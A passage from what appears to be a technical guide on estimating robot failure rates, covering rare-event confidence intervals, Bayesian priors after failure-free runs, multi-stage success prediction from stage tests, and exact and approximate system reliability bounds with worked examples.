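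*Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) compares four interval methods at true rates from one in a million to one in ten, and recommends a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, no method came close to that margin. The Wald interval contained the true rate in only 63% of campaigns, and the Wilson interval in 92%. The Clopper–Pearson and Agresti–Coull intervals both contained it in 98%, but their average relative margins were 2.6 and 3.1.

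When the sample was large enough for a relative margin of about 0.5, the methods performed much more similarly. At a true rate of 0.1% and 16,000 trials, coverage ranged from 94% for Wald to 97% for Clopper–Pearson. McGrath and Burke also calculated how many trials each method needs to keep its coverage between 94% and 96% and its relative margin at or below 0.5.

| True failure rate | Wald | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Agresti–Coull |
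|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 650 | 1,200 | 350 | 350 |
| 1 in 100 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 4,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74,000 | 100,000 | 26,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 74 million | 100 million | 29 million | 47 million |

The Wilson interval needs the fewest trials at every rate except 1 in 10, where it ties with Agresti–Coull, and McGrath and Burke judge it the best overall. Clopper–Pearson needs the most, largely because this criterion treats coverage above 96% as a fault, though such coverage is acceptable for a cautious upper bound.

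Few robot teams can run tens of thousands of physical trials, but aviation has data on that scale. McGrath and Burke estimate about 1.1 accidents per million departures, with a relative margin of 0.40, from Boeing's 2021 figures of 23 recorded accidents in 21.6 million commercial jet departures.

### Fifty clean trials under different priors

Bayesian bounds depend heavily on the prior when there are no failures. The table below applies four priors to a cup robot that has completed 50 trials without failure. Two of the priors come from updating a uniform prior with an earlier version's trials, giving those trials the same weight as the new ones.

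| Prior | Updated distribution | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 51) | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(½, 50½) | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Earlier version failed in 2 of 50 trials | Beta(3, 99) | 2.9% | 6.1% |
| Earlier version failed in 0 of 100 trials | Beta(1, 151) | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The uniform prior gives a bound close to the Clopper–Pearson bound of 5.8%, because it has the same effect as one extra clean trial. The Jeffreys prior lowers the bound by about a third, although testers use both priors to express ignorance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other symmetric Beta priors can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. The more these priors concentrate probability near failure rates of 0% and 100%, the closer the bound gets to zero, because a clean run rules out the rates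 near 100%.

The mean under the uniform prior, 1/52, follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after n successes in a row. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss an alternative prior that gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. If that probability is one half and the rest is uniform, then after 50 clean trials there is a 98% probability that the robot never fails, so the 95% upper bound is 0%. Such a prior may suit a law of nature, but it is hard to defend for a robot because parts such as the gripper wear out.

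Predicting the number of future failures adds further uncertainty. Tuyl and colleagues warn against reading the rule of three as a limit of three failures in the next campaign of the same size, and suggest a limit of four instead. With a uniform prior and 50 trials without failure, the chance of more than three failures in the next 50 trials is 5.6%, and of more than four, 2.7%.

### Should earlier evidence count?

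Winkler and colleagues argue that a team should use an informative prior, because supposedly neutral priors give different results and are unrealistic. A uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to a robot failing more than half the time, which few engineers would believe about a finished product. *The BUGS Book*, a guide to Bayesian software, says that if the choice of vague prior affects the result, the data are probably too few to support a robust conclusion on their own. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, finds no acceptable classical treatment of zero counts. That seems too strong for robot testing, where the Clopper–Pearson bound's coverage guarantee still applies after a run without failures.

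A cautious bound can also backfire when used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder below 2%, while using an informative prior and the mean false-positive rate put it at 5.3%. The higher estimate of the false-positive rate made the positive result less credible, which could lead someone to dismiss a real illness. The same problem arises with a robot's collision alarm that has never given a false alarm.

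The main objection to informative priors is that a short run without failure can't correct a prior that is too optimistic. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5% gets through 50 trials without failure 78% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% does so 99.5% of the time. An optimist and a sceptic would both have expected 50 trials without failure, so the result does little to settle their disagreement.

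In one of Winkler and colleagues' examples, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. With a prior based on the old agent, which caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, the bound is 0.11%. But under that prior, the probability that the rate was below 0.11% was already about 88%, and the data from the 167 patients raised it only to 95%. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, the chance of seeing no reactions would still have been 78%.

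Earlier evidence deserves weight when the team can explain why it applies to the new robot, for example because the arm and the policy are unchanged and only the casing is different. The case is weaker if the policy has been retrained, since retraining can introduce new failures. Lu recommends using substantial prior knowledge where it exists, but without letting it overwhelm the test data. For the cup robot, a team could report the 5.8% bound from the 50 trials first, and then the 2.0% bound, stating that it includes the 100 earlier trials. A customer who doubts that the two versions are comparable can use the 5.8% bound.

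## Can tests of single stages predict how often the whole system fails?

Single-stage tests can predict a robot's end-to-end failure rate if each stage performs as well in its own test as it does in the middle of a real run. In two robot studies from 2026, multiplying stage success rates predicted more than twice as many successes as the robots achieved, though mismatched tests explain part of the gap. Stage tests are still attractive because a tester can try fifty grasps in the time that ten full deliveries take, and can test placing even if the robot rarely gets that far.

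### The chain rule

The probability that every stage passes is the product of the conditional stage success rates:

P(all pass) = P(S₁) · P(S₂ | S₁) · P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) · …

Here S₁ is the event that stage 1 passes, and P(S₂ | S₁) is the probability that stage 2 passes given that stage 1 passed. This chain rule holds no matter how strongly the stages affect one another. It gives the success rate of any series system, which succeeds only if every stage succeeds.

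Suppose the cup robot makes 100 delivery attempts without retries. It finds the cup in 95, grasps it in 86 of those, then carries it to the table in 80 and places it on the mat in 68. The conditional success rates are 95/100, 86/95, 80/86 and 68/80, and their product is 68/100 because the intermediate counts cancel. Stage success rates from end-to-end trials therefore show where the robot fails, but multiplying them only gives the end-to-end rate the tester already had.

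Predicting how often the whole system fails requires stage rates from separate tests. Suppose the tester checks placing on its own by setting the cup upright in the gripper, and the robot succeeds 95% of the time. In the full runs, 60 of the 80 cups that reached the table were upright, and the robot placed 57 of them (95%). The other 20 were tilted, and the robot placed only 11 of them (55%). Both kinds of grasp had counted as successes because the cup stayed off the counter for two seconds. Using the isolated rate of 95%, the tester would predict 76 deliveries, but the robot made 68.

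Multiplying success rates from isolated tests assumes that each stage succeeds as often from the states earlier stages leave behind as from the states the tester prepares. If that assumption is false, more isolated trials won't reveal it, because they only narrow the interval around the 95% success rate measured in isolation.

### The product baseline and the horizon residual

A tester can check this assumption by comparing the product with the result of full runs. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a standard way to do so for software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks such as repairing code. The tester starts the agent at each stage from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are complete, and measures its success rate q there. The product of these rates is the product baseline, P_expected. The horizon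 residual compares it with the success rate in full runs:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

In their example, an agent makes four code repairs and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it starts from a prepared state. The baseline prediction for completing all four is 0.8⁴ = 41%. If the agent completes all four in 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. A residual of zero would mean the prediction was right, and a negative residual would mean the agent did better than predicted.

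The residual is also the sum of one term per stage, ln(q/r), where r is the stage's conditional success rate in full runs. For the cup robot, only the placing term is non-zero, at ln(0.95/0.85) = 0.11, even though the problem starts earlier, when the grasp tilts the cup. Peng and colleagues warn that a term shows the stage where a shortfall appears, which may come after the stage where it began.

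Comparing a prediction from single-stage tests with the results of full runs is fair only if the agent has the same model, tools and memory in both, and if the separately started stages get no more total time or retries than a full run allows. The tester should also define the stages and compute the prediction before the full runs, since dividing the task differently can change the prediction.

Peng and colleagues ran no experiments, and the evidence they cite is about software. On ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 chains of bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures in one setting, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. These results show that the state inherited from earlier steps affects later success, but nobody multiplied the rates to predict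 the outcome of a whole chain. Peng and colleagues found no published study that carries out their full procedure.

The procedure is harder to apply to physical robots because a tester has to put the cup, the arm and the furniture back by hand, whereas a programmer can restore a folder of code exactly. The arrangement set by hand is often tidier than the one the robot leaves behind. Telrandhe and Sharma's cube-moving policy, for example, did much better from positions set by hand than when it continued from its own results.

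### From one object to two

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 145 simulated tabletop tasks, comes close to testing the product formula on robots. Its tasks have one to ten subgoals, each a single pick-and-place action. Learned policies that received the whole instruction at once succeeded in 82 of 96 episodes with one subgoal (85.4%), but in only 99 of 368 with two (26.9%). With five subgoals, they failed in all 216 episodes. If each subgoal succeeded independently at the one-subgoal rate, success with two would be 0.854² = 73%. The benchmark combines three suites of scenes, but squaring the one-subgoal rate within each suite before averaging gives 75%, so the mix of suites does not explain the gap.

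However, the one-subgoal and two-subgoal tasks differ in more than the number of subgoals. All eight one-subgoal tasks have plain instructions such as "put the carrot on the plate". The 30 two-subgoal tasks fall into seven categories, including sorting objects into two containers, moving one object twice and "put everything except the eggplant on the plate". Some also involve objects that don't appear in the one-subgoal tasks, such as toy sushi and a chicken drumstick.

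The kind of instruction can matter more than the number of subgoals. In two tasks in the suite with a Franka robot arm, the robot must put identical fruit in a bin, either two oranges or four limes. In two others, it must put everything in the bin except one or two coloured blocks, which also leaves two or four objects to move. The policy succeeded in 15 of 16 episodes with identical fruit and in none of the 16 where it had to leave blocks out. Squaring the success rate for one subgoal would give the same prediction for both two-object tasks.

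A better comparison gives the policy one short instruction at a time. One diagnostic system in *LADDER* does this by reading the simulator's internal state and issuing the next subgoal only when the current one is complete. Until then, the policy keeps trying. With the same policies, this system succeeded in 77 of 96 episodes with one subgoal (80.2%) and 238 of 368 with two (64.7%), very close to the product formula's prediction of 0.802² = 64.3%. The agreement is partly luck, because the 95% Wilson interval for the one-subgoal rate runs from 71% to 87%, and the tasks are still not matched. But it suggests that much of the drop to 26.9% came from the longer instruction rather than the second object.

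Tests on a physical WidowX arm show a similar pattern. When given the whole instruction, the policy succeeded in 16 of 24 trials with one subgoal and 1 of 84 trials with two or three, for which the product formula predicts 30% to 44%. A system that issued one subgoal at a time, and used a vision-language model to judge whether each was complete, succeeded in 18 of 24 one-subgoal trials and 26 of 84 longer trials (31%, compared with a prediction of 42% to 56%). These tasks have the same mismatch as the simulated ones, so the remaining gap could come from harder instructions or from the states that the first subgoal leaves behind.

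### Kitchen tasks with driving

A robot that drives between workspaces can also make its next stage fail by stopping in a bad position. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated mobile robot on 20 tasks, such as reheating a waffle, with five trials per task. A language model planned each task and sent short instructions to a learned policy, which had succeeded in 80% of separate tests of single skills. As a reference, they computed 0.8^H for each task, where H is its number of subtasks, and averaged the results.

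| Tasks | Average of 0.8^H | Baseline system | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with 2–4 subtasks | 49.6% | 15/65 (23.1%) | 35/65 (53.8%) |
| 7 tasks with 5–15 subtasks | 25.0% | 4/35 (11.4%) | 12/35 (34.3%) |
| All 20 tasks | 41.0% | 19/100 (19.0%) | 47/100 (47.0%) |

The result depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the multiplication. The average task has 4.55 subtasks, so averaging first gives 0.8^4.55, or only 36%. Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the subtask success rates within each task and then averaging across tasks, as Wang and colleagues did.

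The baseline achieved less than half the predicted success rate of 0.8^H, where H is the number of subtasks. The true shortfall may be larger, because the baseline's planner could retry failed subtasks, which should have raised its success rate above 0.8^H. But the 80% was measured on a separate set of single-skill tasks, and the 91 subtasks in these 20 tasks may be harder. If they are, the shortfall should grow with the number of subtasks. The baseline reached a little under half the predicted rate on both short and long tasks, but it had only four successes on the long ones, too few to rule out such growth.

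The failures give better evidence that earlier stages left bad states for later ones. Wang and colleagues traced each of the baseline's 81 failures to the earliest mistake that the robot never corrected. They attributed 17 to planning, 21 to navigation and positioning, and 43 to manipulation. In many of the positioning failures, the robot had driven to the right part of the kitchen, which a test of arrival would count as a success, but had stopped where its arm could not easily reach the object.

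They then added tools to the system one at a time without retraining the policy. A tool that checks the distance to the target and moves the base if necessary raised successes from 29 to 40 in the same 100 episodes. With this tool, 15 episodes that had failed now succeeded, and 4 that had succeeded now failed. Of those 15, 11 had failed because of navigation or positioning. The policy could evidently do many of these tasks when it started from a better position.

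The full system's 47% success rate is above the 41% reference, but the 80% used to calculate that reference is for the policy without the new tools. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the system's stages do better together than alone. On a physical robot, the full system succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the baseline in 5 of 20, but the stages weren't tested separately, so there is no product of stage success rates to compare these results with.

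Counting failures by stage can also mislead readers about which stage has improved. Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47 while the system improved overall. Twelve of the 47 were episodes that had previously failed at planning or positioning and now reached manipulation before failing. Calculating a stage's failure rate requires dividing its failures by the number of trials that reached it, and these counts don't include that number.

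### When stages fail together

A tester can bound the whole system's success rate without knowing how the stages depend on one another. This requires knowing each stage's overall success rate, which is how often the stage passes, or would pass if the robot reached it, across all the conditions of the full runs. The system's success rate is then at least 1 minus the sum of the stage failure rates (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the lowest stage success rate.

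If three stages each succeed 96% of the time, the whole system succeeds between 88% and 96% of the time. The lower limit applies if no two stages fail in the same trial, so that their failures add up to 12%. The upper limit applies if all three always fail in the same 4% of trials. If the stages fail independently, the system succeeds 0.96³ = 88.5% of the time, which is close to the lower limit because rare independent failures seldom coincide. With ten such stages, the limits are 60% and 96%, and independence gives 66%.

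These limits can be wrong if a stage does worse in real runs than in its own test, because the 96% is then wrong too. A tester who knows the conditional rates does not need the limits, since the chain rule gives an exact answer.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims that positively correlated errors lower joint success. With stage success rates held fixed, they raise it. If two stages both have success rate p, and their outcomes have correlation ρ, then

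P(both pass) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table shows the result for two stages that each succeed 80% of the time.

| How the failures coincide | Correlation | Both stages pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same trial | −0.25 | 60% |
| As often as chance would produce | 0 | 64% |
| More often than chance | 0.5 | 72% |
| Always in the same trial | 1 | 80% |

A trial in which both stages fail counts as one failed trial, so for the same stage failure rates, more overlap between failures means fewer failed trials. Differences between objects can cause this overlap. Suppose the cup robot passes the finding and grasping stages 95% of the time each with mugs, but only 65% of the time each with wine glasses, which are hard to see and grip. With equal numbers of mugs and wine glasses, each stage averages 80%, but the robot passes both in (0.95² + 0.65²)/2 = 66% of trials, rather than the 64% given by multiplying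 the two averages.

When an error in one stage makes later stages more likely to fail, its effect on joint success depends on whether the earlier stage passed. Suppose the first stage succeeds 80% of the time, and the second succeeds 80% of the time after a pass but only 30% of the time after a failure. The errors are positively correlated, but joint success is still 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, because the trials in which the second stage does worse had already failed. Joint success falls when a stage passes but leaves a worse state, as when the robot lifts the cup at an angle. If this lowers the second stage's success rate after a pass from 80% to 60%, joint success drops to 48%, whatever the correlation between the stages.

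### Retries and recovery

The product formula assumes that the robot goes through the stages once and in order, but many robots can try again. A Markov chain can model such a robot as moving between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The next table gives a small chain for the cup robot. The chain leaves out the finding stage and merges carrying and placing into one delivery stage.

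| Current stage | Stage passes | Robot returns to grasping | Task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 80% | 15% (missed, cup still standing) | 5% (cup knocked to the floor) |
| Delivery | 90% | 6% (cup dropped but unbroken) | 4% (cup broken) |

Write g for the probability of eventual success when the robot is about to grasp, and d for the same probability when it is about to deliver. Then

g = 0.80d + 0.15g and d = 0.90 + 0.06g.

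Solving these equations gives g = 0.72/0.802 = 89.8%, a failure rate of about 10%. Multiplying the first-attempt success rates gives 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, a failure rate of 28%, which is almost three times as high. With retries within the grasping stage included, grasping eventually succeeds 0.80/0.85 = 94% of the time, and multiplying by 90% gives 85%. This is still too low because it leaves out the cups that the robot drops during delivery and picks up again.

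A time limit lowers the success rate. Each round has a 72% chance of success and a 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.06 = 19.8% chance of sending the robot back to grasping. With time for only two rounds, the success rate is 0.72 + 0.198 × 0.72 = 86%.

In the chain, a second grasp is also as likely to succeed as the first, but retries are often not independent. If the success rate of grasping falls to 40% after a miss, the probability of success within two rounds is 81% instead of 86%. The tester can represent this with a separate state for "has just missed", but must then run enough trials from that state to estimate its probabilities.

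Robots often repeat their mistakes. In *LADDER*, systems that used learned policies completed no further subgoal after the first 28% of the time budget in half of their failed episodes. If each new attempt had an independent chance of success, they would have completed more subgoals in the remaining time. *LADDER* reports that policies spent most of the budget moving aimlessly while trying to reach an object.

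Such repetition can make the product formula overestimate success on longer tasks, as it did for the diagnostic system that issues one subgoal at a time. With five subgoals, the formula predicts 0.802⁵ = 33% success, but the system succeeded in only 24 of 216 episodes (11%). Most of these episodes allowed 100 time steps per subgoal, as in the one-subgoal tasks, and the robot could use time saved on one subgoal for another, which should have raised success above 33%. The subgoals in the longer tasks must therefore have been harder for the policy, or the robot must have undone some that it had completed.

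Both probably happened. Longer tasks put more objects on the table, and some involve objects or movements missing from the one-subgoal tasks. In the two suites with a WidowX arm, the system never reached 22% of subgoals in one and 43% in the other because it was still retrying earlier ones. In the Franka suite, about 7% of subgoals were completed and later undone, usually because the robot picked the object up again. A Markov chain can include returns to an earlier stage, whereas the product formula assumes that a completed stage stays complete.

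For tasks with retries or several possible routes, Peng and colleagues recommend replacing the product with a simulation of this kind, built from stage tests that start in states the system actually reaches. For the cup robot, that means testing grasps that follow a miss, and testing placement with one tilted cup for every three upright ones, as in the full runs. A simulator can restore such states exactly, while a tester with a physical robot can recreate them approximately from photographs of earlier runs. Either way, the tester needs some full runs to learn which states occur and how often.

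## How is an interval for the whole system built from stage tests?

If each stage succeeds as often in its own test as it does in a full run, a tester can estimate the system's success rate by multiplying the stage success rates. The tester then calculates how far off that estimate could be by chance. For example, if a robot's grasping, carrying and placing stages each pass 48 of 50 separate tests, its estimated success rate is 0.96³ = 88.5%, so its estimated failure rate is 11.5%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate ranges from 18.5% to 37.8%, depending on the method.

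All the methods below assume that the robot is a series system without retries and that repeated tests of the same stage are independent. They also need separate stage tests, because stage counts from full runs don't make the estimate of the overall failure rate more precise.

### Stage counts from full runs

Gong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation*, had a robot take steamed buns out of a two-tier steamer and put them on a plate, a task with five stages. Of 20 trials, 13 passed the first stage, 11 the second, 9 the third, 6 the fourth and 3 the fifth. Multiplying the conditional success rates gives

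13/20 × 11/13 × 9/11 × 6/9 × 3/6 = 3/20.

The intermediate counts cancel, as they did in the cup robot's 100 delivery attempts, leaving a success rate of 3/20, or 15%. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate, 5% to 36%, also depends only on the 3 and the 20.

One might still hope that five stage counts carry more information than one final count, but the variance cancels too. If a stage passes s of m attempts, it adds approximately 1/s − 1/m to the variance of the logarithm of the product. For the bun task, the sum is

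(1/13 − 1/20) + (1/11 − 1/13) + (1/9 − 1/11) + (1/6 − 1/9) + (1/3 − 1/6) = 1/3 − 1/20,

which is the variance for 3 successes in 20 trials. The stage counts would add precision only with a further assumption, for example that picking up a bun is as easy as picking up a paper cup, so that the tester could pool grasps from two tasks.

Published stage rates are also easy to misread. The study reports rates of 65%, 55%, 45%, 30% and 15% for the five stages, each out of all 20 trials. Multiplying these as if they were conditional rates would give a success rate of 0.7%. The study's main measure for the physical robot is "task progress", the average of the stage rates, which is 42% for this task. Across all five tasks, average progress was 69%, while the robot completed the whole task in 53% of trials.

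### The delta method and the bootstrap

The delta method approximates the distribution of an estimate with a normal distribution. It works on the logarithm of the success rate because logarithms turn the product into a sum, and the variances of independent stages then simply add. In the formula that Peng and colleagues give, a stage with success rate q in m tests contributes (1 − q)/(mq), which is the 1/s − 1/m used above. The three stages together give

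3 × 0.04/(50 × 0.96) = 0.0025,

so the standard deviation is 0.05. The logarithm of 88.5% is −0.122, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs from e^(−0.122 − 1.96 × 0.05) to e^(−0.122 + 1.96 × 0.05), or 80.2% to 97.6%. For a one-sided bound, 1.645 replaces 1.96, and the failure rate is at most 18.5%.

This is related to the Wald interval and has similar faults. If each stage had failed once in 50 tests instead of twice, the upper end of the interval for the success rate would be 100.8%.

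The parametric bootstrap uses simulated test campaigns instead of a normal curve. In each campaign, a computer draws a new number of passes for each stage, as if the true success rate were exactly 96%, and multiplies the three simulated success rates. After thousands of campaigns, 5% of the products are at or below 81.1%, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 18.9%. The interval can't extend past 100% because no simulated rate can exceed 100%.

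*Transform-Resampled Double Bootstrap Percentile with Applications in System Reliability Assessment* (Gong, He and Li, 2025) describes both methods as first-order accurate, meaning that the error in their coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so quadrupling the tests only halves the error. The paper's remedy adds a second layer of resampling, but it applies to stages whose tests record a time to failure rather than a pass or fail.

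With pass-or-fail counts, the error is worst for reliable systems. In *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, Leemis (2006) simulated 1,000 campaigns for each of several true success rates, with three equally reliable stages tested 23, 28 and 84 times. The table gives the share of campaigns in which a nominal 95% bound held. The delta bound here applies to the product itself, not to its logarithm.

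| True success rate of each stage | Bootstrap | Delta method |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| 99% | 73.8% | 73.0% |

When every stage succeeded 99% of the time, both methods overestimated the system's reliability in more than a quarter of campaigns.

### A separate bound for each stage

The Bonferroni correction splits the permitted error among several bounds so that they all hold at once with the required confidence. With three stages and a total error of 5%, each stage gets 1.67%. If each stage fails two of its 50 tests, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate at that level is 14.6%. If all three bounds hold, the system succeeds at least 0.854³ = 62.2% of the time, so its failure rate is at most 37.8%.

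This bound has at least 95% coverage for any number of tests. It also holds if the results for different stages are related, for instance because a badly calibrated camera affected both the grasping and placing tests. The other methods assume that these results are independent.

The interval is very wide, mostly because the calculation multiplies the worst failure rates that the three stages' bounds permit. All three stages are unlikely to be that bad, since the tester would have had to get lucky results in every one. Even without the correction, the three ordinary 95% bounds would give a system failure rate of up to 32.0%, and the probability that all three hold could be as low as 0.95³ = 85.7%.

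### Multiplying Beta distributions

With a uniform prior on each stage's success rate, 48 passes and 2 failures give a Beta(49, 3) posterior. A Bayesian analyst draws a success rate for each of the three stages from its posterior, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The product is above 74.9% in 95% of draws, so the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is 25.1%. With the Jeffreys prior, the bound is 22.4%.

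A uniform prior on each stage's success rate implies a pessimistic prior for the whole system. With three stages, the expected system success rate before any tests is 0.5³ = 12.5%, and there is only a 3% probability that the robot succeeds more than half the time. Each additional stage makes the implied prior more pessimistic, even if the engineers only divide the same task into smaller steps.

Multiplying independent draws also assumes that the result for one stage gives no information about another. That is doubtful if the same learned policy does both the grasping and the placing, since a policy that is good at one is probably better than expected at the other.

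### Buehler's exact limit

In 1957, Buehler published a method that keeps Bonferroni's guaranteed coverage but treats the stages jointly. He developed it for the product of two small probabilities, such as the chance that two safeguards both fail, and statisticians have since extended it to other systems. It works as follows for the three-stage robot.

1. Order all the possible results from best to worst. With 50 tests of each stage there are 51³ = 132,651 possible results, and the usual choice is to order them by estimated system success rate. The results at least as good as the observed one are all those with five failures or fewer in total, plus the observed result itself. Any other split of six failures ranks slightly lower. For example, 47 × 48 × 49 is less than 48 × 48 × 48.
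2. Consider every combination of true stage success rates. For each, compute the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one.
3. Exclude every combination for which that probability is 5% or less. The lowest system success rate among the remaining combinations is the 95% lower limit.

The next table shows four of the combinations.

| True stage failure rates | System success rate | Probability of a result at least as good | Excluded? |
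|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, 7%, 7% | 80.4% | 5.1% | no |
| 7.2%, 7.2%, 7.2% | 79.9% | 4.3% | yes |
| 19.8%, 0%, 0% | 80.2% | 5.1% | no |
| 20%, 0%, 0% | 80.0% | 4.8% | yes |

The lowest remaining success rate for the system is 80.1%, which occurs when one stage fails 19.9% of the time and the other two never fail. The upper bound on the system's failure rate is therefore 19.9%, slightly higher than the delta and bootstrap bounds and about half the Bonferroni bound.

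The guarantee holds because the limit can be too high only if the exclusion rule excludes the true combination, which happens only when the result is among the best 5% that the true combination would produce. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) restates a classical proof that no other method that follows the same ordering and uses no random draw can give a higher lower limit without losing the guarantee.

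In Li's examples, which use very few tests, this method gives a tighter limit than Bonferroni. If one stage passes all six of its tests and the other passes all eight, the 90% lower limit on the system's success rate is 0.681, compared with 0.417 from Bonferroni. If they pass four of six and seven of eight, the limit is 0.315, compared with 0.144.

The method can still be conservative. Li calculated its coverage exactly for six tests of one stage and eight of the other by going through all 63 possible results. With true stage success rates of 70% and 80%, the 90% lower limit was at or below the true system success rate in 94.1% of campaigns. With stage rates of 80% and 90%, this was always the case, because the true system rate is 72% and even a perfect result gives a limit of only 68.1%.

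### Choosing the order and finding the minimum

The limit can depend on how the tester orders the possible results in the first step. Ordering by the estimated success rate ignores how many tests each stage had, so one failure in 10 tests counts the same as 10 in 100. Kabaila (2001), in *Better Buehler confidence limits*, proved that in large samples the limit is less conservative if the tester orders the results by an approximate confidence limit, such as the one from the delta method. The tester has to choose the ordering before seeing the data, or divide the permitted error among the orderings tried.

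The interval given by Buehler limits can get longer as the estimated reliability rises, as *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) shows with examples. This doesn't affect the coverage, but it makes the limits harder to explain to a customer.

A more serious practical problem is finding the lowest success rate in the third step, since an incomplete search can set the limit too high, which is unsafe. In Li's example with six and eight clean tests, a search might stop at the combination in which both stages succeed 85% of the time. The rule doesn't exclude this combination, so the program would report its system success rate, 0.7225, as the limit instead of 0.681. If the true stage rates were 80% and 90%, the system would succeed 72% of the time, and 11.3% of campaigns would produce a perfect result. The reported limit would be too high in all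 of those campaigns, although a 90% limit should be too high in at most 10% of campaigns.

Li's program divides the possible stage rates into boxes and discards a box only after proving that it can't contain a lower answer. Whenever the program stops, the figure it reports is at or below the true limit. On each of four test problems, the program came within 0.00001 of the limit in under a third of a second, but none had more than two stages. The computation grows quickly with the number of stages, and Gong, He and Li note that heavy computation has limited exact methods to simple systems.

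A tester can get a simpler exact bound by matching the tests. Before looking at the results, the tester groups the first grasping, carrying and placing tests together, then the second of each, and so on. Each set of three passes with the same probability as a full run, so the 50 sets are equivalent to 50 end-to-end trials. If the six failures are in different sets, 6 of the 50 sets fail, which gives a Clopper–Pearson bound of 22.3%. This is slightly worse than Buehler's 19.9% but needs no special software.

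### When no stage fails

If all three stages pass all 50 tests, the methods' bounds differ much more. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate for both sets of test results.

| Method | 2 failures in 50 at each stage | No failures in 50 at any stage |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 18.5% | 0% |
| Parametric bootstrap | 18.9% | 0% |
| Buehler | 19.9% | 5.8% |
| Beta distributions, Jeffreys prior | 22.4% | 7.5% |
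| Beta distributions, uniform prior | 25.1% | 11.6% |
| Bonferroni | 37.8% | 21.8% |

When no stage fails a test, the delta and bootstrap intervals have zero width. A stage with no failures adds nothing to the delta variance, and the bootstrap simulates that stage with a 100% success rate, so it never produces a failure there. As Leemis points out, the bootstrap treats a stage that passed 2 of 2 tests the same as one that passed 100 of 100. Even one stage with no observed failures distorts the bound, because the method treats that stage as if it could never fail.

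Leemis tried to repair the bootstrap by giving a Beta prior to each stage that passed all its tests. In his example, three stages passed 21 of 23, 27 of 28 and 82 of 84 tests, and the lower bound on the system's success rate was 74.6%. When he changed the second result to 28 of 28, the estimated success rate rose by three percentage points. The bound rose to only 74.8% with a uniform prior, and with other priors it ranged from 72.5% to 78.5%. With the uniform prior, the bound held in all 1,000 simulated campaigns once the true stage success rates reached 94%, so it was too cautious. For a single stage with 23 tests, Leemis searched a wide range of Beta priors and found none that gave accurate coverage at every true success rate. He recommended that testers ask an expert for a rough estimate of the stage's reliability and choose the prior to suit it.

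Buehler's limit has a simple formula in this case. If the stages have success rates r₁, r₂ and r₃ and pass all of their n₁, n₂ and n₃ tests, the probability of that perfect result is r₁^n₁ · r₂^n₂ · r₃^n₃. For a given system success rate R, this is highest when all the failures belong to the stage with the fewest tests and the other stages are perfect. The probability is then R^n, where n is the smallest of the three numbers. Setting it to 5% gives

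R = 0.05^(1/n).

With six failure-free tests of the first stage and eight of the second, as in Li, the limit at 90% confidence is 0.1^(1/6) = 0.681, and the second stage's two additional tests do not change it.

With 50 clean tests of each stage, the formula gives a success rate of at least 94.2% and so a failure rate of at most 5.8%, the same bound as after 50 clean end-to-end trials. A team that ran only 20 clean grasping tests but 500 clean tests each of carrying and placing would have a bound of 13.9%, the same as after 20 clean full runs. This is because each matched set needs a grasping test, so the remaining 960 carrying and placing tests can't form complete sets.

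### When stage tests are worth their cost

For a reliable robot with few stages, testing every stage once gives only slightly more precision than one full run. By the delta formula, the 150 tests in the three-stage example, 50 of each stage, estimate the success rate about as precisely as 52 full runs. The advantage of stage tests grows with more stages or more failures, because many full runs then end before the robot reaches the later stages. The table shows how many full runs would match the precision of 50 separate tests of every stage.

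| Success rate of each stage | 3 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 52 full runs | 60 full runs |
| 80% | 64 full runs | 166 full runs |

The bun task is one of the harder cases, since only 6 of its 20 trials reached the final stage. Testing each of its five stages separately 20 times would have been about as informative as running 46 full trials, if the stages succeeded as often in isolation as they did in the full runs.

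Stage tests can also save time. If each test in the three-stage example takes a fifth as long as a full delivery, 150 of them take as long as 30 deliveries. But if the tester has to tidy the kitchen and reposition the robot by hand before every test, three stage tests may well take longer than one delivery.

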